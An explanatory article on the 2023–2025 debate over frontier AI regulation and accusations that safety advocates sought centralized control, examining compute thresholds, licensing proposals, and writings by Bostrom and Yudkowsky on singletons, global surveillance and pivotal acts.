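# Accusations that AI safety advocates sought centralized control, 2023–2025

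## What was being fought over, and what were safety advocates accused of?

From 2023 to 2025, lawmakers and officials in the United States and Europe debated whether the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems needed special rules. Many supporters of strict rules came from AI safety, a field whose members worry that advanced AI could cause catastrophes. They proposed pausing the training of larger systems, setting limits tied to computing power, and requiring developers to get official permission. Opponents said such rules would give control of AI to a few companies, a national government or a world government. Some also said that safety advocates wanted this outcome, and quoted older writings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as proof.

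### Models, weights, compute and licences

Most of the proposals concerned frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. In 2023 the standard example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published that July that became a main target for critics, defined the term more narrowly, as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, the paper argued that some duties should apply before anyone had shown that a given model was dangerous.

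Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and sell access through a service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its publisher cannot take it back. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers case-by-case access to a model called LLaMA, and users posted the weights online within about a week. That July, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. A company running a service can block a user or withdraw a feature, but someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model for a new purpose without asking. A rule that makes developers answer for how people use a model is therefore much harder on open-weight developers.

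Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained why regulators are drawn to controlling compute. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy. Training a frontier model can take thousands of chips in a data center that uses a lot of power, so it is detectable. A government can deny someone chips or measure how much computing they do, and only a handful of firms dominate the key steps of chip production.

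These properties make a compute threshold possible. This is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The US executive order of October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the model threshold in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

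Critics are alarmed by the same few chokepoints that interest regulators, because an authority that can use them to see and stop dangerous training can also see and stop training it merely dislikes. Sastry and colleagues listed the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute and recommended excluding small-scale computing.

Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models, whereas a reporting duty only requires them to tell the government what they are doing. Anderljung and colleagues described two kinds of licence. A licence to deploy would resemble drug approval, where a company develops the product first and must satisfy a regulator before selling it. A licence to develop would be required before training, on the reasoning that thieves can steal a model before its release. They thought licensing was justified only for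 the highest-risk activities, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulation that covers them to serve their own interests, often by keeping rivals out. It can happen without bribery. A regulator with too few experts of its own has to rely on what companies tell it, and Anderljung and colleagues identified this as one way capture could happen in AI. They suggested several remedies, including waiting periods before former regulators could work for the firms they had overseen.

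### An outline of events

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause on training large models, which Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, announced to its newsletter readers.
- **16 May 2023.** Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable AI efforts, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing records.
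- **30 October 2023.** President Biden signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), under which developers above the compute threshold had to report their training plans and safety tests. They did not need permission.
- **29 September 2024.** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which according to The Hill would have required safety testing of powerful models before public release.
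- **May 2025.** Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a change of tone that Fortune (2025) set against his earlier call for licences.
- **1 July 2025.** The Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill; the ban had already passed the House, as The Markup (2025) reported.

The dispute over state laws was still going on in late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast published *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

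### The camps

Safety researchers and campaigners agreed that voluntary promises were not enough, but disagreed about much else. The researchers included Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The campaigners included the Future of Life Institute and, in California, the three groups that jointly issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024): the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Much of the money for AI safety work came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses reasoning and evidence to try to do the most good, and critics stressed that connection.

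The AI companies never united behind one position on regulation. OpenAI's chief executive asked for licences, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the white paper's authors. Anthropic, which shared the worry about extreme risks, stayed off the author list because the paper focused on licensing, a source there told TIME in August 2023. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had called licensing "bad policy". IBM's witness at the May 2023 hearing wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Meta published its models' weights and defended doing so. By 2025 Microsoft and Meta were treating the ban on state AI laws as a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

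Open-source developers depend on models they can download and change. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which makes tools for building AI applications, argued that licensing could increase industry concentration and harm innovation. His colleague Yacine Jernite objected to a world where a company hires people it considers good and then asks everyone else to trust them.

While Jernite worried about unaccountable companies, free-market analysts worried about the state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, warned that finding unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance, and doubted that China would follow the same rules. People on the same side therefore meant different things by "centralized control," and a rule that addressed one concern could easily make the other worse.

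Accelerationists, whose online movement is called e/acc, hold that AI should be developed as fast as possible. Venture investors, who fund start-ups in exchange for part ownership, often took the same side and had a financial interest in whether start-ups would need permission to compete.

### Three accusations that are easy to confuse

**The claim about consequences** is that safety rules would concentrate power, whatever the intent behind them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, made this case at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023. Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model's weights and allow it only a restricted service. Those who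 hold the full model would gain an advantage over everyone else, including governments, and that advantage would grow because AI helps to build better AI. Licensing would then require newcomers to ask permission before they could catch up.

This argument does not assume that anyone has bad intentions. Howard's essay began as a "red team" review of the white paper, a deliberate search for its flaws, and Anderljung and colleagues thank him for his feedback in their acknowledgements. The argument is most open to challenge in its use of the word "guarantee", because the white paper did not call for one. It proposed matching restrictions to assessed risk, from no restrictions to a refusal to release, so how much power would have shifted depends on where in that range regulators placed actual models.

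**The claim about motives** is that safety advocates wanted the concentration of power, and the evidence offered for it comes mostly from texts. A critic takes Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and presents a bill with a compute threshold as the first step towards building one. The same quotation can support either claim, which is one reason people conflate them. Howard, for instance, cites Yudkowsky's proposal of airstrikes on unauthorized data centers to show what enforcement would take. Since people could link their home computers to train a model, he argues, only bombing and the surveillance of all computers would make the controls work. A critic of motives would quote the same proposal as evidence that the safety movement had wanted concentrated power all along.

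**The charge of regulatory capture** is that companies used safety as a cover for shutting out rivals. The obvious example is Altman's testimony, in which the head of the company with the world's best-known AI product asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. A competitor without a licence would be shut out. TIME put the suspicion mildly, describing the companies and national security figures who wanted limits as "possibly motivated by commercial incentives". GeekWire reported from the hearing that Altman told senators he did not mean the scheme for existing models and wanted scrutiny to fall on the few largest developers, including his own company. That answer weakens the charge somewhat but doesn't settle it, because a small developer may later want to build a frontier model and would then need a licence.

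The accusation of capture is true only if a firm shaped the rule for its own benefit. A law can also entrench the leading firms by accident, because they can afford lawyers and testing teams and a start-up can't. In that case, the critics would be right about the law's effects but wrong to accuse the companies of shaping it for their own benefit.

Because the accusations differ in this way, a good answer to one often doesn't answer the others. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and that its designers should actively combat this. People who secretly hoped to concentrate power would have had little reason to publish that warning, except perhaps for show, so it is evidence against the claim about motives. It doesn't rebut the claim about consequences, because regulation could still strengthen incumbents even if its advocates foresaw that effect.

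The 2023 executive order is the reverse case. Its reporting requirement fell far short of central control, and anyone who predicted that the order would give a few firms control of AI was relying on what might come after it. But we can infer little from the order's mildness about what its supporters hoped for in the long run. They could have included people who wanted a world government for AI and saw the order as a beginning, as well as people who would have been appalled by a world government but thought the order was a sensible precaution.

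The problem with the accusation of regulatory capture is that it was aimed at people in different positions. When a senator asked Altman about his pay, he replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. If so, he would not have profited from its shares, but the company would still have gained from having fewer competitors. Even if OpenAI did want regulation to limit competition, that would prove nothing about a campaigner at a nonprofit with no product to protect, or about Anthropic, which disliked the licensing proposal enough to keep its name off the paper.

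Meta, the leading corporate opponent of AI restrictions, argued against limits on open release. TIME noted research arguing that Meta profits from the improvements outsiders make to its models, under a licence that prohibits larger-scale commercial use. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit a view on AI regulation, it would discredit Meta's view as well as that of the leading corporate supporter of restrictions.

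## What do the writings on singletons, pivotal acts and global surveillance say?

The claim about motives rests on a handful of texts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote between 2005 and 2023. Critics tended to quote only a sentence or two from them. A sentence about world government might define a term, predict the future, work out what would follow from an assumption, or recommend a policy, and only a recommendation is good evidence of what its author wanted.

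### A world with one decision-maker

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) takes the term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom's singleton would have one decision-making agency at the top, with at least two powers. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

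Bostrom's concept of a singleton is much broader than a world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values, even though nobody would be in charge of it in the usual sense. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each party has a reason not to.

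Bostrom's note also discusses the singleton hypothesis, which is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. He points to a historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He thinks surveillance, lie detection, mind-control technology and AI might make a singleton easier to form, while cryptography might make some kinds harder. A group with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep everyone else from catching up. Once formed, a singleton might last forever, because surveillance and mind control could prevent any challenge from within.

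The remark about mind control looks terrible on its own. In context it is a prediction, and permanence is at least as much a reason to fear a singleton as to hope for one. But Bostrom does give reasons why someone might favor a singleton, provided it was of a good type:

- It could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war.
- It could prevent a race to colonize space that burned up the resources out there. The economist Robin Hanson had built a model in which this happens unless there is a singleton.
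- It could stop a state, an elite group or a single person from getting superintelligence first and using it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's wealth.
- It could steer humanity away from evolutionary paths that lead somewhere awful, by deliberately changing which traits succeed.

He then lists the disadvantages, starting with the obvious risk that a singleton might turn out bad. States go bad too, but a country with a ruinous economic system loses ground to its rivals, some of its people leave, and the rest can see that life is better elsewhere. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton. Some kinds of singleton would also add layers of bureaucracy, and a country that tried to create one by force could start a disastrous conflict. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton could also be dangerous.

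Bostrom worried that a small group could use superintelligence to take over, which is close to what critics of AI regulation feared in 2023. He thought a singleton formed in advance might share the benefits more fairly, whereas Howard wanted to keep the technology in as many hands as possible. There are good arguments for Howard's approach. But Bostrom's note is an analysis that mildly favors good singletons, and it doesn't propose any institutions or actions.

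### The urn of inventions

Fourteen years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compared invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back.

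Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Any inventive science student could then have destroyed a city. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or rounded up all the glass. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and the authorities raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning banned materials.

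Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the world as it is now, where states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

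Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true. He regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

- Destruction could become too easy, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a thing whatever the punishment. In a world of 7.7 billion people, that is over 7,000 people.
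- Powerful actors could gain a strong incentive to cause destruction. If it had been easy to track nuclear submarines during the Cold War, whichever side struck first might have survived, and each would have feared that the other was about to strike.
- A great many people could each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warmed it by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three.
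- A technology could carry a hidden danger that careful people overlook. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium wouldn't contribute. A mistake like that about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere would have ended human history.

Bostrom lists four possible ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He rejects stopping technology in general because it would require nearly all inventive activity in the world to cease, and because he considers permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe in its own right. He favors slowing particularly dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this mostly delays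 the danger. It can't protect people for long if the means of destruction are permanently easier to develop than the defenses.

Changing people's motives wouldn't do enough either. If a single person can destroy the world, the number of people who want to has to fall to zero. Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut the risk from easy destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how powerful a new weapon would be. One that lets an average person kill at least a million people may be about as likely to kill a million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of would-be attackers would therefore prevent catastrophe only if the weapon's power fell in a narrow range.

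That leaves policing for individuals and small groups, and governance for states. Some vulnerabilities would require both. Bostrom thinks that with both in place, it would be safe to continue scientific and technological development even in a vulnerable world, so he isn't arguing for stopping progress.

AI plays a smaller part in Bostrom's paper than the paper's later use in the AI debate might suggest. His examples of easy destruction come mostly from nuclear physics and biology. He lists AI among the technologies that might give states an incentive to strike first, and in a note he describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or give up its lead to someone more reckless. He treats that race as a problem of incentives among powerful actors. He says it is unclear how domestic surveillance could help with such problems, and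 he suspects that on balance it might make them worse. A critic who uses the paper to show that AI safety leads to surveillance of everyone must therefore also assume that AI will put mass destruction within reach of ordinary people. The paper doesn't make that claim, though some safety advocates did believe it, especially about open-weight models and biological weapons.

### The High-tech Panopticon

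The most damaging passage is a vignette of about a page in which Bostrom illustrates really intensive surveillance. It describes a version of the panopticon, a prison laid out so that guards can watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can speak to the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

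The names sound like satire, and perhaps Bostrom meant them to make readers uneasy, but he also discusses the cost seriously. He writes that if monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. (For 7.7 billion people, the total would be a bit over $1 trillion.) He thinks the system would plausibly save money at that price, because it would also prevent ordinary crime. The $140 is a hypothetical price in an argument about affordability, not a quote for a system he proposes to buy.

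Nick Bostrom says several times in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" that he is not recommending stronger policing and global governance. He writes that he will say almost nothing about their potential downsides, and that nobody should take this silence to mean that the arguments against them are weak. Near the end he does describe some of the downsides. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else timid and conventional, and if a bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He says that whether these measures would be desirable all things considered depends on matters beyond the scope of the paper.

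Bostrom goes further in other passages. He says his argument gives a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons might outweigh. He argues that waiting for a clear threat may be a mistake, since the warning could come hours or days ahead and the system would take years to build. He suggests that one could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would carry its own risk. He thinks even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He also says that, as far as this one argument goes, it would be satisfactory for a single superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

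His practical suggestions are much milder, and nearly all of them concern biology. He proposes background checks for people who work in certain labs, better tracking of key equipment, stricter checks on customers who buy biotech supplies, and better systems for whistleblowers. In the paper's opening summary, he suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. This looks a lot like the AI proposals of 2023, and a critic of AI licensing could fairly have quoted it as an example of the same approach. He also mentions licensing to discourage amateur genetic engineering. The neck tag probably became famous because it is much more frightening than these ideas.

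The paper makes a conditional argument and states that it examines only one side of the question. It is therefore analysis, though it does lean towards stronger control and is easy to mistake for advocacy.

### Objections from before the regulation fights

People sympathetic to Bostrom made the first objections. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper and began by calling himself a big fan. He objected that Bostrom left out the downsides of more governance because people already knew them. Hanson argued that looking for unnoticed harms of strong governance is as worthwhile as looking for unnoticed benefits. The published version of Bostrom's paper keeps the sentence Hanson objected to.

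Hanson also doubted that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage. Many people in technology were saying so, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He added a comment from Anders Sandberg, one of the people Bostrom thanks in the paper, who had looked at the lethality of weapons over time and found no strong trend in what small actors could do. This removes one reason for thinking that a black ball is close, but it doesn't refute a hypothesis about future inventions, because the first black ball would break any earlier trend.

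Hanson's objection most relevant to policy borrows the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. There are extreme but unlikely scenarios in which the world perishes from too little governance, and others in which it perishes from too much. Considering only the first kind will always favor more control, but Hanson thought it might be very hard to weigh the two kinds against each other.

In 2021 the objections became more political. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized a field in which a small, unrepresentative group of scholars decides which catastrophes matter and which drastic remedies deserve consideration. Émile Torres, whose earlier work is cited in Bostrom's paper, attacked longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a key moral priority, and treated the surveillance proposal as an example of what it could be used to justify. Critics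 on the left therefore suspected that Bostrom's ideas could serve authoritarian ends before accelerationists took up the same suspicion.

Maxwell Tabarrok's 2022 essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is the most detailed reply to Bostrom, and it anticipates much of the later case against AI regulation. Tabarrok accepts that the urn may contain black balls, but supposes that each has an antidote, a white ball that makes it harmless, as a good vaccine might for an engineered disease. In the simplest case, the urn contains one black ball and its antidote. Someone who draws one ball at a time has a 50 percent chance of drawing the black one first, but drawing both together is safe. In this model, faster and wider progress reduces the danger.

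One reader raised a serious objection to this in the comments, which is that inventing a vaccine isn't the same as vaccinating everyone. A disease may only have to be released once, whereas a defense may have to work everywhere and all the time, so a civilization could have both the disease and the vaccine and still die. That seems right to me, at least when the attack is quick and the defense takes years to roll out.

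Tabarrok's second argument, that a global surveillance state would itself be dangerous, is stronger. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's 15 percent threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A global surveillance state would have to crush dissent to survive, and it would have strong reasons to block inventions that threatened its position and to build dangerous weapons for itself. Bostrom also gives no mechanism to keep such a state working for humanity. A government that can solve a coordination problem may choose not to, and Tabarrok notes that governments subsidize fossil fuels within their own borders, where no foreign rival forces them to. He predicted that intervention in AI was more likely to serve the military, or to protect large technology companies by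 raising barriers to entry, than to slow AI down in a principled way.

Tabarrok was less careful about what Bostrom had said. He quotes Bostrom as writing that it would be "unacceptable" for even a single state to fail to set up continuous surveillance and control of its citizens. Bostrom was discussing a pathogen so dangerous that a single malicious use could kill billions, and Tabarrok leaves out the end of the sentence, which allows for other mechanisms that would prevent misuse just as reliably. He also writes that Bostrom "suggests" having the state take everyone's batteries, but Bostrom was describing what desperate governments might try after bombs had begun to destroy cities.

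A commenter named Zach objected that Bostrom never claimed that a small chance of the hypothesis being true requires controlling everyone on Earth. Tabarrok conceded that he had been "a little sloppy", but answered that good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered disease without mass surveillance. Zach replied that, by Bostrom's definition, an invention that ordinary defenses could stop wouldn't be a black ball. Tabarrok then quoted the paper's policy summary, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some scenarios before anyone invents the weapon. Tabarrok took this as a position Bostrom advocates. The reader who had criticized the antidote argument agreed that Tabarrok had overstated the recommendation, but thought Bostrom should have been clearer, given how many people had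 come away with the same impression.

Zach has the stronger argument about the wording. But Bostrom put that sentence under the heading "Policy Implications", so it isn't unreasonable to read it as a policy recommendation. The debate had reached this point before Adam Thierer, and later the investor Peter Thiel, brought the paper into the dispute over AI.

### Pivotal acts

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gives a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in all areas, will kill everyone. He sees the central difficulty as alignment, or getting a powerful AI to do what its makers intend. He uses the pivotal act as a step in his argument that this problem can't be avoided.

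He argues that GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world with AI, he expects five more groups to be able to do the same. A careful group that refuses to build a dangerous system, or builds one too weak to be dangerous, therefore only delays the disaster, because somebody else will soon build a stronger one. In his view, while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it to do something large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

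Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". He says he doesn't advocate it. Tiny machines would have to hunt down every GPU in an extremely complicated environment, which would make the AI directing them needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to gauge difficulty, and calls it a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take. He thinks a reader who checks whether some alignment plan could yield an AI capable of burning all GPUs will usually find either that it couldn't or that such an AI would be hard to align.

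Yudkowsky rejects burning all GPUs as a plan, so it is wrong to write that he proposed it, but he still holds that somebody must carry out some act of roughly that size. He says he gives no real candidate because all known pivotal acts are outside the range of things people can respectably discuss, and he expects them to stay there. He picked an example that he could disown when people were shocked. A critic who concluded from this that the real plan was something the public wouldn't accept would have had some grounds for it. In the same text, he says he would accept an AGI that performed the necessary task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people, which is even easier to quote against him. He means this to show how bad he thinks the alternative is, because he regards everybody's death as nearly certain otherwise.

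People disagreed about what counted as a "pivotal act". In a discussion titled *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one participant doubted that bombing chip factories would leave the world better off ten years later. Another answered that ten more years to work on alignment would surely count as pivotal if the alternative was death within months. A contributor then reported having changed the entry on Arbital, an online reference site, after checking with Yudkowsky, so that the term would refer only to good actions that transform the situation. This definition left open who decides whether an act is good, which was the central concern for people worried about concentrated power.

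In 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who also worried that AI could cause human extinction, argued against developing AGI with the intention of carrying out a pivotal act. He reasoned that a company planning to impose its will on the world gives everyone else a reason to distrust it and race against it, which makes the situation it fears more likely. He preferred that many institutions, including governments, share the work of making the world safe.

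A group that carried out a pivotal act would meet roughly half of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It would have shown that it could stop anyone from building a rival AI, but it might not control taxes, territory or anything else. If the AI destroyed some hardware and was then switched off, the act need not create any lasting authority. It is fair to ask whether a group with that much power would stop there, and Yudkowsky doesn't answer that in his passages on pivotal acts. In them he mostly predicts failure, but he also says what somebody ought to do if they could, which brings the passages closer to advocacy than anything in the 2005 note.

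### What Yudkowsky asked of states

The essay that Yudkowsky published in TIME on 29 March 2023 is clearly advocacy throughout. The Future of Life Institute's open letter had just asked for a pause of at least six months. Yudkowsky respected the people who signed it but didn't sign himself, because he thought it asked for far too little.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down all large GPU clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. Lowering the cap was a response to a problem he had raised in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that restraint by the big players would only postpone disaster unless both hardware and software stopped progressing. Governments would also track every GPU sold and immediately make agreements to keep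 the banned work from moving abroad.

The essay became notorious for its proposals on enforcing the ban. It said that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a war less than a violation of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should make it explicit in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

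Two days later Yudkowsky wrote in a clarification that he hadn't called for nuclear strikes on anybody and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should destroy the data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. This is a correct reading of the sentence about running some risk. But when he quotes that sentence, he replaces the middle with an ellipsis, omitting the words that rank preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Those words support Vice's blunt headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, fairly well, but not the stronger claim that he wanted to start a nuclear war.

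On LessWrong, a forum where many of Yudkowsky's regular readers discuss AI, people who had read *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed sharply about whether it called for violence. One compared the plan to existing treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which have clear terms and known means of enforcement. Another replied that a country that never signed a treaty can't violate it, so the airstrike would simply impose one group's will on an outsider. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same objection. Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance that declared its intention to strike an outsider would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. But he maintained that force under a publicly declared rule differs from what people ordinarily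 call violence, since a country can know the rule and avoid the attack.

The plan would let no company, army or government keep a frontier AI, so it can't be a scheme to capture the technology for its supporters. In a pivotal act, by contrast, a single group has the most powerful AI in the world and uses it on everyone else. But the plan would still concentrate power, because somebody has to track the chips, set the ceiling and order the airstrikes. In the essay, a coalition of powerful states would do this, and countries that had never agreed to the rules would have to live under them. Howard had good reason to cite the airstrikes to show what enforcement might involve.

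Yudkowsky's later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes a draft treaty from his organization that would put the expensive chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centers and allow them to run only under international supervision. He also complains that some accelerationists put the words "bombing datacenters" in his mouth, when he had written about destroying a rogue data center to uphold an international ban. The difference matters because the shorter phrase could also describe an attack by an individual, and he argues that such attacks would be wrong and wouldn't stop AI. It matters less to someone who objects to central control, since Yudkowsky's own description of the treaty includes international supervision.

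## How much central control would the proposed rules have created?

How much central control a compute threshold would have created depended on what developers had to do after crossing it. Some proposals would have required them to publish a document, and others to wait for permission from an official who could refuse.

The proposals also differed in how close they came to being law. Governments adopted California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the 2023 executive order and the European Union's AI Act. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but it did not become law. The rest came from researchers and advocates. Anderljung and colleagues set out options in their white paper. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), Luke Muehlhauser listed measures he personally favored while working at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. In *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer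 and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, announced a complete bill that it wanted Congress to adopt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, drafted an international treaty in 2025.

The table runs roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Proposal | Threshold | Prior permission? | Who decides | What officials could inspect or stop | Open weights |
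|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | No | Developer | Incident reports and risk summaries; fines | Free to release, with a published report |
| RAISE Act (2025), as the legislature passed it | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | No | Developer, then the state | Safety protocols and incident reports; fines | Free to release unless the risk was unreasonable |
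| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 operations | No | Developer | Training plans and test results; no power to stop | Ordered a study |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | No | Developer, then the European Commission | Documents and the model itself; can order withdrawal | Free to release, but with full duties above the threshold |
| SB 1047, as passed (2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | No | Developer, then the state and courts | Audits and protocols; court orders | Developer had to consider modified copies |
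| SB 1047, spring 2024 | 10^26 operations, or equal performance | No, but a safety determination before training | Developer, then the state and courts | Certifications; court-ordered shutdown or deletion | Very hard to certify as safe |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | Perhaps 10^26 operations | Yes, if lawmakers chose licensing | A licensing authority | Training, security and release | Possible limits from 10^24 or 10^25 |
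| Muehlhauser (2023) | For exports, about $1 billion of compute | Yes | US government | Chips, clusters and training; remote shutdown | Export controls above the threshold |
| Center for AI Policy bill (2024) | 10^24 to register; permits for riskier models | Yes | A new federal agency | Hardware, training, weights and release | Close to impossible for riskier models |
| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | Monitoring from 10^22; ban above 10^24 | Yes | An international body | Nearly all large groups of AI chips | None above the ban |

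### What a threshold catches

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers. One is its parameters, which is another name for its weights. The other is the number of tokens, or words and pieces of words, in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

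training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives an estimate of 8.4 × 10^23 training operations. This rule is accurate enough for this purpose. For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, it gives 5.9 × 10^23, while Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) lists 5.76 × 10^23.

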